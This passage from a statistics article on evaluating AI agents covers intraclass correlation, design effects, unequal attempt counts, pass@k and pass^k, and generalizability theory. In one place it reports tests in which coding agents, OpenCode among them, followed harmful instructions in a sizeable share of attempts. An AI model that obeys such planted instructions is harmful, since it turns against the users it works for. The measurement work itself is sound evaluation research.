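A few tasks that a model never solves can produce almost all of the correlation. GPT-6 Astra's ICC was 0.93 on all 50 tasks, but it would be zero on the 44 that remain after removing the six it failed in every run. Agents from three companies reached the same top score of 91.6% on these 50 tasks, so some of the six may be impossible for all of them, or the automatic check may be rejecting correct work. With the fast connection, Astra passed 45 tasks at least once, so at least one of the six was possible.

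Tasks can also resemble one another. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the small agent's success rate ranged from 7% to 34% across the larger code repositories. If an evaluation takes many tasks from each of a few repositories, 1 + (m − 1)ρ underestimates the design effect because it treats the tasks as independent.

Random scoring errors lower the measured correlation between attempts at the same task. For example, if half of all attempts succeed, ρ is 0.8, and a judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 5% of cases, the measured correlation is 0.65.

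The effect is much stronger when success is rare. If a model succeeds half the time on one task in fifty and never on the others, ρ is 0.49. Wrongly passing 1% of the failed attempts cuts the measured value to 0.25. But if a judge makes the same mistake on every attempt at a particular task, the error becomes a consistent difference between tasks and can raise the correlation. A time limit that attempts at some tasks always exceed can do the same.

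### Using these values when success is rare

For an evaluation in which the model often succeeds, these measurements are a reasonable basis for planning. An evaluator with no data could assume ρ is about 0.7, then replace that value with an estimate from the first few attempts at each task.

The published correlations are a much weaker basis for interpreting a thousand failures. Three of the settings had a success or damage rate below 10%: GPT-4o on GAIA's Level 3 and both of Khurdi's groups of models. Their correlations, 0.304, 0.212 and 0.124, are among the lowest published. But the first comes from only 26 questions, and the other two depend on the few pairs of model and task with any damage (7 of 100 and 13 of 80). In the group of five models, leaving out the two pairs with the most damage, both involving the Mistral model, lowers the ANOVA estimate from 0.38 for all 100 pairs to 0.17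 for the remaining 98.

The retry formula helps to judge whether a borrowed correlation is plausible. When success is rare, borrowing 0.8 from a coding benchmark means assuming that a model that has just completed a dangerous task for the first time would succeed again about four times in five. That is plausible if the task depends on a piece of knowledge that the model either has or lacks, but less plausible for a long attack in which any of many steps can go wrong by chance.

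The correlation can be high even when success is rare. Qwen3-235B had 13.0% accuracy on GAIA and an ICC of 0.736, so after answering a task correctly once, it had about a 77% chance of doing so again. There is still reason to expect a lower correlation on tasks at the limit of a model's ability. The high value on the coding benchmark is partly due to the many tasks that the agent nearly always solves, and a set of harder tasks may contain none of these.

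For the example evaluation of 20 tasks with 50 attempts each, the worst-case upper bound is 3.1% if ρ is 0.2 and 11.4% if ρ is 0.8. Published values of ρ span this range, but none comes from a test of dangerous capabilities that models almost always fail. An evaluator who assumes 0.8 gets a bound only a little lower than the 13.9% that requires no assumption about ρ. Assuming 0.2 would require evidence from tasks of the same kind, attempted by a model that succeeds about as rarely.

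## Unequal numbers of attempts and unequal weights

The design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes that every task gets m attempts and the same weight in the final score. Many evaluations meet neither condition. Evaluators repeat expensive tasks less often than cheap ones, and some attempts crash or run out of time. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can solve a task may stop after the first success. One looking for a dangerous capability may make extra attempts at the tasks that look most promising.

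Combining runs from several experiments also makes the number of attempts per task unequal. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small coding agent attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and never solved 59% of them. This is much weaker evidence that the agent can't solve a task if it made 6 attempts than if it made 31. If the agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail 6 attempts in a row 53% of the time, but 31 in a row only 4% of the time.

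A strict protocol can prevent some of this. *ThunderSync* allows three attempts per task and rules out adding a fourth based on the scores. If an infrastructure fault spoils an attempt, its replacement must use the same task and random seed. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, and the researchers may not drop the task to improve the score.

### The design effect for pooled attempts

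Let m_i be the number of attempts at task i, so that n = Σm_i. The pooled rate is the total number of successes divided by n. The number of successes on task i has variance m_iμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m_i − 1)ρ], as before but with m_i in place of m. Adding these variances over the tasks and dividing by n² gives

Var(pooled rate) = μ(1 − μ)[1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ] / n, where m̃ = Σm_i² / Σm_i.

The design effect is therefore 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ. It requires the numbers of attempts to be unrelated to the tasks' success probabilities.

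The quantity m̃ is the size-biased mean number of attempts. If someone picks one of the n attempts at random, m̃ is the average number of attempts at the task it belongs to. Tasks with many attempts come up more often, so m̃ is larger than the ordinary mean m̄. The average of m_i² is m̄² plus the variance of the m_i, and dividing by m̄ gives

m̃ = m̄(1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the m_i divided by their mean.

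Suppose the evaluator in the example spreads the thousand attempts unevenly, with 10 attempts at each of ten tasks and 90 at each of the other ten. The mean is still 50 attempts per task, but the standard deviation is 40, so CV² is 0.64 and m̃ is 82. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect rises from 15.7 to 25.3 and the effective sample size falls from 64 to about 40.

The evaluator could get a more precise pooled rate by keeping only the first ten attempts at every task, which leaves 200 attempts with an effective sample size of 54. The other 800 attempts lower the precision because they make the pooled rate depend mostly on ten of the twenty tasks.

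Using the ordinary mean in the formula hides this loss. In one of Noonan's simulations, with groups of 1 to 16 members, using the ordinary mean made the predicted standard deviation 29% too small. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in *Survey Methodology*, examined 15 national samples from the European Social Survey. Norway averaged 18.7 interviews per area, but the correct value for the formula was 44.1. If ρ were 0.05, the first number would give a design effect of 1.9 and the second 3.2.

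*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) recommends allowing for unequal group sizes in medical trials when their coefficient of variation exceeds 0.23. At 0.23, m̃ is only about 5% above the mean group size. The coefficient in the example is 0.8.

### Averaging over attempts or over tasks

An evaluator can calculate a success rate for each task and average these rates instead of pooling the attempts. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, define both figures for tests of whether harmful instructions can misdirect coding agents, and use the pooled rate as the headline figure.

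The task-averaged rate estimates μ, the chance of success on a task drawn at random from the population. The pooled rate estimates the chance of success when tasks are drawn in proportion to their numbers of attempts. This is useful if the attempts come from a log of real requests, where common requests should count for more than rare ones. If the numbers of attempts merely reflect what each task cost to run, the pooled rate describes a mixture of tasks of no practical interest.

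For a given set of tasks, the expected pooled rate exceeds the average success probability by Cov(m_i, p_i)/m̄, where m_i is the number of attempts at task i, p_i is the probability of success on that task, and m̄ is the mean number of attempts per task. Suppose half the tasks have 90 attempts each and half have 10, and the model has a 20% chance of success on each task in the first group and no chance on the others. The average success probability is 10%, but the expected pooled rate is 18%. Noonan found a difference of this kind in data on 500 questions with 8 to 135 rows each. The share of scores below a cutoff was 89.1% when every row had equal weight and 84.1% when every question did.

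If the numbers of attempts are unrelated to the success probabilities, both rates estimate μ, and the evaluator can choose the more precise one. The task-averaged rate has variance

μ(1 − μ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m_h] / J,

where m_h = J/Σ(1/m_i) is the harmonic mean of the numbers of attempts. In the uneven example m_h is 18, which gives an effective sample size of 59, compared with 40 for the pooled rate.

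### The best weights

Pooling gives each task a weight proportional to m_i, and averaging over tasks gives them all the same weight. The most precise weights lie in between. Let the estimate be Σa_ip̂_i, where p̂_i is the observed success rate on task i and the weights a_i add up to 1. The variance of p̂_i is μ(1 − μ)/e_i, where

e_i = m_i / [1 + (m_i − 1)ρ]

is the effective number of attempts at the task. The variance of the estimate is therefore μ(1 − μ)Σa_i²/e_i. Moving a little weight from one task to another changes this sum at a rate that depends on a_i/e_i for the two tasks. At the minimum no such move can help, so a_i/e_i must be the same for every task. The best weights are thus proportional to e_i, and the effective sample size is simply Σe_i.

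In the uneven example, e_i is 2.70 for a task with 10 attempts and 3.25 for one with 90, so a task with nine times as many attempts should get only 1.2 times the weight. The sum of e_i over all tasks is 59.5.

| Effective sample size | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate, 10 or 90 attempts per task | 198 | 40 | 17 |
| Task-averaged rate, same attempts | 195 | 59 | 28 |
| Best weights, same attempts | 234 | 60 | 28 |
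| 50 attempts at every task | 290 | 64 | 28 |

The best weights are those of the pooled rate when ρ = 0 and equal across tasks when ρ = 1. Here the pooled rate is more precise than the task average only if ρ is below about 0.05. Most published correlations for AI agents are above 0.5, so using the task average loses almost no precision. It also has a clear meaning and doesn't require an estimate of ρ, which makes it the better default.

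Medical statisticians often reach the opposite conclusion, because their correlations are much lower. Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006), in *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, considered trials in which a fifth of the clinics recruit four fifths of the patients. With ten clinics per arm and a correlation of 0.005, a trial that weighted clinics equally would need 1,057 patients per arm to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 464 using the best weights.

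The same imbalance in the example evaluation would put a total of 800 attempts on four tasks and 12 or 13 on each of the others. At ρ = 0.3, the pooled rate would have an effective sample size of only 20, compared with 58 for the task average.

### Weights for importance or difficulty

Some test suites deliberately give certain tasks more weight, for instance because they are harder or represent a more serious threat. Kish proposed a separate design effect for unequal weights. If each attempt has a weight w, it is

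n·Σw² / (Σw)²,

where both sums run over all the attempts. This equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. It is the factor by which unequal weights raise the variance when the observations are independent and have the same variance.

Suppose every task gets 50 attempts and ten of the twenty tasks have three times the weight of the others. Kish's factor is then 1.25, and multiplying it by the clustering factor of 15.7 gives a design effect of 19.6 and an effective sample size of 51. The product is exact here if the weights are unrelated to the success probabilities, because every task has the same number of attempts and all attempts at a task share one weight.

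With unequal numbers of attempts, the product can be far from the true design effect. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived the general result in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*. Kish's factor stays the same, but the clustering factor becomes 1 + (b* − 1)ρ. Here b* is the square of each task's total weight, summed over tasks and divided by Σw² over all attempts. The usual shortcut replaces b* with the mean number of attempts per task. The next table compares the two for the uneven example at ρ = 0.3.

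| Weight of each attempt | Kish's factor | b* | Effective sample size | With the mean (50) in place of b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 82 | 40 | 64 |
| 1/m_i, so that all tasks count equally | 2.78 | 18 | 59 | 23 |
| Three times higher at tasks with 90 attempts | 1.05 | 89 | 35 | 61 |

The second row is the task-averaged rate. Its weights are very unequal, which gives a large Kish factor, but they also stop the tasks with 90 attempts from dominating the result. The shortcut accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but leaves out this benefit. Using the size-biased mean of 82 instead would give an even worse estimate, an effective sample size of 14.

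Gabler and colleagues conclude that Kish's formula gives a conservative value. Their proof replaces b* with a weighted average of the group sizes, which is never smaller than b*. The proof does not cover the plain mean of the group sizes, which can make an estimate look much more precise than it is, as the first and third rows show.

Weights based on difficulty violate an assumption behind Kish's product. *Understanding Complex Design Features via Design Effect Models* explains that Kish derived it for "haphazard" weights, which are uncorrelated with the outcomes. Suppose that a model has success probability 0.2 on half the tasks in a population and 0.8 on the rest, and that the suite gives the harder tasks three times the weight. The weighted score then estimates 35%, whereas the unweighted mean is 50%. With 20 randomly drawn tasks and 50 attempts at each, Kish's product gives an effective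 sample size of 43. A direct large-sample calculation gives about 83, because the heavily weighted tasks have success probabilities closer to the weighted mean. The product can also overstate the effective sample size, if the heavily weighted tasks differ most from one another.

### When the number of attempts depends on the results

All these formulas assume that a task's number of attempts is unrelated to its difficulty. Stopping at the first success violates this assumption, because harder tasks then get more attempts.

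Consider ten tasks with success probability 0.5 and ten with 0.02, so that the average is 26%. The evaluator runs each task until the model succeeds or has failed 50 times. An easy task takes two attempts on average and a hard one about 32. In total, the model succeeds about 16 times in 338 attempts, a pooled rate of 4.8%.

Averaging over tasks overcorrects. Half of the easy tasks are solved on the first attempt, and because the evaluator then stops, their observed rate stays at 100%. The expected observed rate is 69% for an easy task and about 38% when averaged over all tasks.

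Making extra attempts at promising tasks can bias the pooled success rate upwards. Suppose ten tasks have success probability 0.2 and ten are impossible. The evaluator makes ten attempts at each task, then 80 more at each task where at least one attempt succeeded.

| Rule for the number of attempts | True average | Expected pooled rate | Expected task-averaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first success, at most 50 attempts | 26% | 4.8% | 38% |
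| 10 attempts, then 80 more after any success | 10% | 18% | 9% |

A design effect cannot correct these estimates, because it changes only the width of the interval around them, and that width may also be wrong. In the data on 500 questions, Noonan found that questions with more rows tended to have lower scores. The formula gave 5.55 as the factor by which grouping multiplies the standard deviation, but resampling whole questions gave 4.46. In a synthetic comparison where he made group sizes independent of scores, the formula was accurate to about 2%.

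One remedy is to use only the attempts that the evaluator would have made regardless of the results. In the first case, these are the first attempts at each task, and in the second case, they are the first ten. Their success rates are unbiased, but the evaluator loses the information in the later attempts.

A likelihood can use every attempt even when problems have different numbers of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each problem its own budget and fits a beta-binomial model to the successes and attempts. If the decision to continue depends only on the recorded passes and failures, the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve the success probabilities, so it doesn't change the fit. The fit still assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across problems. The stopping rule can't be ignored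 if the evaluator adds attempts because the transcripts looked promising, since the number of attempts then carries information that the passes and failures don't.

Timeouts can have a similar effect. Dinu and Zeba planned one attempt at each of 61 harmful cases for five coding agents, 305 in all, and lost 15 to timeouts. One agent, OpenCode, followed the harmful instruction in 23 of its 54 completed attempts, or 43%. Its rate for all 61 cases could be from 38% to 49%, depending on how the seven missing attempts would have ended. Dinu and Zeba warn that leaving out incomplete cases doesn't remove the bias and that a timeout doesn't prove the agent was safe. However, if a test measures what a model can do within a fixed budget, running out of budget is a failure by definition.

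### No successes after unequal attempts

If every attempt fails, the pooled rate and the task average are both zero, however the evaluator weights them. The bounds depend on the probability of that result, which is now a product with a different factor for each task:

P(no success) = E[(1 − p)^(m₁)] × E[(1 − p)^(m₂)] × … × E[(1 − p)^(m_J)].

Under the beta-binomial model, each factor has the same form as with equal attempts, but with m_i in place of m. The table compares the resulting bounds for a thousand failures, using ρ = 0.3 for the bounds that depend on ρ.

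| Upper bound after 1,000 failures | 50 attempts at every task | 10 or 90 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success probability on these 20 tasks | 0.30% | 1.48% |
| μ, beta-binomial | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| μ, effective sample size | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| μ, worst case for this ρ | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| μ, no assumption about ρ | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The fixed-task bound changes most. With unequal attempts, the naive bound of 0.30% applies only to the average success rate weighted by attempts per task. The model might be able to succeed only on the ten tasks with few attempts. Those tasks had 100 attempts in total, all failures, so their average success rate is bounded at 2.95%, and the average over all twenty tasks is therefore bounded at 1.48%.

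The population bounds change little, because ten attempts at a task already provide most of the information that 90 would. The third row uses the effective sample size of 59.5 from the best weights. The pooled rate's effective sample size of 40 would give a needlessly high bound of 7.3%.

These bounds remain valid if attempts stop at the first success. The rule takes effect only after a success, so a complete run of failures has the same probability as it would with fixed numbers of attempts. Dropping tasks, however, weakens the bounds. If five of the twenty environments crash and the evaluator leaves them out, the assumption-free bound rises to 18.1% and applies only to the kinds of task whose environments work.

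## Design effects for pass@k and other best-of-several scores

The mean success rate describes a single attempt. For someone who can try a task several times and keep the best result, a more relevant score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability p_i, this probability is

q_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% within 100 attempts. Three of the problems had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on each attempt. Within ten attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time.

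### Who benefits from the best attempt

A success among k attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems when given one attempt and 77.5% when given 100. When Chen and colleagues instead picked from the 100 attempts the one with the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, the model solved 44.5%.

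D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong score for agents that operate a computer, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or deleted a file, whereas a failed program can be thrown away. They also consider benchmarks that always start from the same state and respond in the same way. They prove that on such a benchmark, a script that stores one successful run per task from k attempts and replays it blindly has an expected success rate exactly equal to the original agent's pass@k.

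Their objection is convincing for an assistant that has to get a user's task right the first time. It is weaker for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target software, where failures have little consequence and one working attack is enough. pass@k is a reasonable score for that attacker, but not for one whose first failure would alert the defenders.

### Estimating pass@k from more than k attempts

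The simplest estimate comes from making exactly k attempts at each task and counting the tasks with at least one success. This is right on average but can vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made m = 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. With c successes in m attempts at a task, their estimate is

q̂_i = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. The fraction is the share of these choices that contain only failures, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures.

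The estimate is unbiased because any given set of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and averaging over all such sets leaves that expected value unchanged, even though the sets overlap. The method requires k to be no larger than m, so estimating pass@500 from fifty attempts per task would require an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed.

Putting the observed success rate p̂_i into 1 − (1 − p̂_i)^k gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. With one success in ten attempts, this formula gives a pass@5 of 41%, whereas the unbiased estimate is 50%, because half of all choices of five attempts include the successful one. Using the formula is equivalent to drawing the five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

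This bias can distort comparisons between models. If a task's success probability is 0.1, its true pass@5 is 41%, but the shortcut gives an average of 35% with ten attempts and 40% with fifty. A model would therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator ran more attempts.

The sampling temperature can also differ between published scores. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A task's success probability changes with temperature, so scores from different temperatures can't be combined to calculate ρ.

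### Why the pooled success rate gives too high a score

Calculating pass@k from the pooled success rate μ, as 1 − (1 − μ)^k, causes an error in the opposite direction. It overstates pass@k whenever k is at least 2 and tasks differ in their success rates, because those differences make it more likely that all k attempts at a task fail.

For k = 2, the pooled formula 1 − (1 − μ)^k overstates pass@k by exactly Var(p_i), or ρμ(1 − μ). For larger k, the excess depends on the whole distribution of success probabilities. If a model has success probability 0.1 on 5% of tasks and zero on the rest, μ is 0.5% and the pooled formula gives a pass@50 of 22%, but the model can't solve more than 5% of the tasks however many attempts it makes.

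*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the error on a benchmark of business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. It reports results for 18 models on 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Every attempt started from a fresh copy of the database, because shared records would have made pass@k unreliable. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, the chance of it failing all 20 attempts at a given task would have been about one in two million. But its pass@20 was 89.35%, so it failed every attempt at about 54 tasks.

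### Two parts of the variance

As with the mean success rate, the error in an estimate of pass@k comes from the draw of tasks and from chance within each task. Let v(p) be the variance of the unbiased estimate for one task with success probability p. For J tasks drawn independently, the law of total variance gives

Var(estimated pass@k) = Var(q_i)/J + E[v(p_i)]/J.

Milletarì and Kundu derive v(p) exactly:

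v(p) = Σ w_r [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], where w_r = C(k, r) C(m − k, k − r) / C(m, k),

and the sum runs from r = 1 to k. To see where this comes from, choose k of the m attempts at random, and then independently choose k again. The two choices share r attempts with probability w_r. They then contain 2k − r different attempts, so both consist only of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared none, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k), and the difference is their covariance. For k = 1 the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/m.

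For example, suppose a model's success probability is 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. Its pass@5 is 75%. The following table gives the standard error when pass@5 is estimated from 20 randomly drawn tasks.

| Attempts per task | Method | Standard error of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One block of five | 9.6 points |
| 50 | Ten separate blocks of five | 4.3 points |
| 50 | All choices of five attempts | 3.9 points |
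| No limit | True q_i for each of the 20 tasks | 3.2 points |

Using every possible set of five from the same fifty attempts gives slightly more information. If the claim is only about these 20 tasks, the error in the last row is zero, and the standard error with fifty attempts is 2.3 points.

An evaluator who wants the error for the task population can divide the sample variance of the J per-task estimates by J. The result includes both parts, so the evaluator doesn't need to calculate them separately.

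The choice of k can also determine whether a comparison finds a difference. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Its mean success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across the five business areas. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost level. They attribute this pattern mainly to the model succeeding more often at tasks it could already solve. Raising a task's success probability from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 30 points to its pass@1 but less than a hundredth of a point to its pass@20.

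### A standard error of zero

The formula for v(p) requires the true success probability, which the evaluator doesn't know. Replacing it with the observed rate gives a standard error of zero for any task with no successes. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove the true probability is zero.

Suppose a task has a success probability of 0.02 and all fifty attempts at it fail. The estimated pass@10 is then zero, with a standard error of zero, although the true value is 18%.

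For a single task, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has a positive width even when every attempt fails. If all fifty of fifty attempts fail, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for the success probability p is 7.1%, the same to one decimal place as the Clopper-Pearson limit. Because pass@k rises with p, an upper limit on p can be converted directly into one on pass@k.

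With the one-sided exact bound used elsewhere, m failures at a task limit its pass@k to

1 − 0.05^(k/m).

Fifty failures therefore limit the task's pass@10 to 45% and its pass@50 to 95%. The pass@50 limit is so high because fifty failed attempts make up only one failed trial of pass@50.

### The correlation between blocks of attempts

Suppose that the evaluator makes two separate blocks of k attempts at the same randomly chosen task, and counts a block as a success if any attempt in it succeeds. Given the task, the blocks are independent and each succeeds with probability q_i. Writing Q for pass@k, the correlation between their outcomes is

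ρ_k = Var(q_i) / [Q(1 − Q)].

This is the intraclass correlation with blocks in place of attempts, so ρ_1 is the ordinary ρ. With B blocks per task, the design effect for the share of successful blocks is 1 + (B − 1)ρ_k. Two blocks of k attempts also form one block of 2k, so the earlier formula for calculating ρ from pass@1 and pass@2 becomes

ρ_k = 1 − (pass@2k − pass@k) / [Q(1 − Q)].

The correlation between blocks can be very different from the correlation between single attempts, as three populations of tasks show.

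| Population of tasks | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks at 10%, the rest impossible | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Beta distribution with mean 1.92% and ρ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 75% of tasks at 20%, 25% at 80% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In the population with 5% solvable tasks, one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. But fifty attempts at a solvable task produce at least one success 99.5% of the time, so a second block of fifty nearly always repeats the result of the first. Ten such blocks per task, or 500 attempts, provide only as much information as 1.005 independent blocks. For a population claim about pass@50, the task is effectively the unit of analysis, and the evaluator can gain precision only by adding tasks.

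Under the beta distribution, the correlation rises more slowly because many tasks have small but positive success probabilities. A second block of fifty attempts still solves some tasks that the first missed.

The correlation falls instead when every task is fairly easy to solve within k attempts. In the population with success probabilities of 20% and 80%, almost every block of fifty attempts succeeds at both kinds of task, and the rare failures are mostly due to chance. So ρ measured on single attempts can't be used as the correlation for pass@k, or even to tell whether that correlation is higher or lower.

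The same method works for other best-of-several scores, including those with no simple formula in p_i. For example, if a program picks one of 100 answers by log-probability, each block of 100 answers produces one pass or fail. An evaluator can run several blocks per task and estimate the correlation between those results.

### When no task is solved in k attempts

The thousand failures in the example evaluation give an upper bound of 13.9% on pass@50 for the population, which is the share of tasks that the model would solve within fifty attempts. The evaluation contains only one block of fifty attempts per task, so the correlation between blocks doesn't affect this bound. The bound also applies to pass@k for any smaller k, because the model can't solve more tasks with fewer attempts.

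An attacker may make more attempts than the evaluator did. For k of at least m, the bound on pass@k for the population is

1 − 0.05^(k/n),

where n is the total number of attempts. To derive it, let x be a task's probability of failing all m attempts. Its probability of failing k attempts is then x^(k/m), and by Jensen's inequality the average of this over tasks is at least (E[x])^(k/m). A thousand failures have at least a 5% probability only if E[x] is at least 0.05^(1/J), which gives the formula.

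The same formula holds for every k when the score describes only these twenty tasks, for the same reason that the naive bound is valid for a fixed list of tasks.

| Attempts available to the attacker (k) | Bound on average pass@k for these 20 tasks | Bound on pass@k for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 2.95% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 77.6% | 77.6% |

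The two bounds meet at k = 50, the number of attempts the evaluator made per task. For smaller k, the worst population is a mix of tasks that the model always solves and tasks it never solves, while for larger k all tasks in the worst population are equally hard. A success probability of 0.30% on every task is compatible with a thousand failures, but an attacker who made 500 attempts at each task would solve more than three quarters of them.

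A report that a model "solved none of the tasks" has to give the number of attempts per task. Without it, readers can't tell for which values of k the result bounds pass@k.

### Four harmful prompts out of 328

A disclosure can also report a best-of-several count without making the unit clear. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 covered 328 prompts with five responses each, and counted four prompts where the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If one such response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate of 4/328, or 1.2%, is a pass@5 score that treats a more harmful response as a "success". Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this per-prompt rate.

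The four prompts could have produced anywhere from four to twenty harmful responses, so the observed rate per response could be between 0.24% and 1.22%. According to the card, about half of the model's responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which rules out both extremes but leaves most of the range possible.

The correlation also can't be estimated without the missing counts. If each of the four prompts had one harmful response, the estimated ρ would be about zero and the 1,640 responses would count as nearly independent. If all five responses to each of the four were harmful, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 328.

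Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would answer both questions. Kaur's reporting template includes the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, and an event count in the same unit as the sample size. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures, she found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and no description of how responses depended on one another.

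### When all k attempts have to succeed

The score pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Each task contributes p_i^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in m attempts is C(c, k)/C(m, k), the fraction of k-attempt subsets that contain only successes. Milletarì and Kundu obtain the variance of this estimate by replacing 1 − p with p in the formula for v(p).

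The errors from the two shortcuts change direction because the curve p^k bends the other way. Using a task's observed success rate in p^k overestimates the true value on average, and using the pooled rate underestimates it when tasks differ. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts on the business tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%, but Li and colleagues report 47.53%.

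The correlation between blocks again depends on k. If a model always succeeds at some tasks and is unreliable at the rest, the correlation approaches 1 as k grows, and more blocks on the same tasks stop being useful. If there is no task at which the model always succeeds, the correlation eventually falls towards zero, and so does pass^k.

A standard error of zero is just as misleading for pass^k. A task with 20 successes in 20 attempts gets an estimated pass^20 of 100% with a standard error of zero, but a task with a true success probability of 0.95 would also succeed on all 20 attempts 36% of the time.

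## When a high correlation counts as reliability

A high intraclass correlation (ICC) makes repeated attempts less informative for an evaluator who wants to measure a model's success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues, however, treat a high ICC as a sign of reliability. They recommend publishing it beside the accuracy, with 0.75 or more counting as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, and anything lower as poor. If two agents have similar accuracy, they would prefer the one with the higher ICC.

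They give the example of two agents that each answer 73% of questions correctly, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On their scale, the first is more reliable. But if each agent made ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and we used the results to estimate accuracy on similar questions, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points for the first agent and only 2.7 for the second.

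A high ICC makes it easy to measure how hard each task is for the model, but difficult to measure the model's overall success rate from a limited number of tasks.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for the reliability of an average. Applied to tasks, reliability is the correlation between the success rates from two separate sets of m attempts at the same tasks. The covariance of the two rates is Var(p_i), or ρμ(1 − μ), and each has variance μ(1 − μ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Dividing the first by the second gives

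R_m = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The effective number of attempts per task is R_m/ρ, so R_m is also the fraction of the 1/ρ ceiling that the evaluator has reached.

With 50 attempts per task and ρ = 0.3, R_m is 0.96, so 96% of the variance in the observed success rates comes from real differences between tasks. This makes the rates reliable for identifying which tasks are hard for this model. For an evaluator estimating the model's success rate on the whole population of tasks, however, the same 96% is the share of the error variance that comes from the draw of tasks.

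*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing, uses the formula in the first way, with drawings as the things measured and each rating as a repeated measurement. In an earlier collection of human ratings, a single rating had a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight had 0.84. The benchmark requires at least 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings per drawing so that their average reaches a reliability of 0.75. The same rule would suit an evaluator who wants to sort tasks by difficulty, for instance to find those at the limit of a model's ability. At ρ = 0.7, two attempts per task would be enough.

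The formula assumes that each added measurement is equivalent to the earlier ones. Independent attempts at one task meet this condition, but new questions may not. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) compared 889 sets of test responses and found that longer tests had only about half the gain in reliability that the formula predicts. The comparison was between different tests rather than shorter and longer versions of the same test, so the result doesn't contradict the formula.

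The ICC is also a poor measure of how consistently an agent behaves, because it depends on how much the tasks differ. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-5's ICC was about twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as improved consistency. Their published variances imply that two runs of GPT-5 on the same question disagreed about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's runs agreed more often because nearly all of them failed.

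### Generalizability theory

The Spearman-Brown formula accounts for only one source of error, whereas generalizability theory accounts for several at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan developed it in a 2001 textbook.

An investigator first chooses the *object of measurement*, which in an exam is usually the student. The conditions that could have been different, such as the tasks and the examiners, are *facets*. Each student has a *universe score*, which is the student's average score over all the tasks and examiners that the investigator would accept. An observed score differs from the universe score because the student met only some of those tasks and examiners.

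A *generalizability study* then estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance due to students, each facet, and their interactions. A *decision study* uses these components to predict the error of other designs, such as one with more tasks and fewer examiners.

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) uses a Californian science test as an example. Students did five practical tasks, including testing lake water to find out why fish were dying, and three raters scored each task from 0 to 4. The variance between students was 0.298, and the variance between raters was only 0.003. The largest variance component was the interaction between students and tasks, at 0.493, because students who did well on one task often did badly on another.

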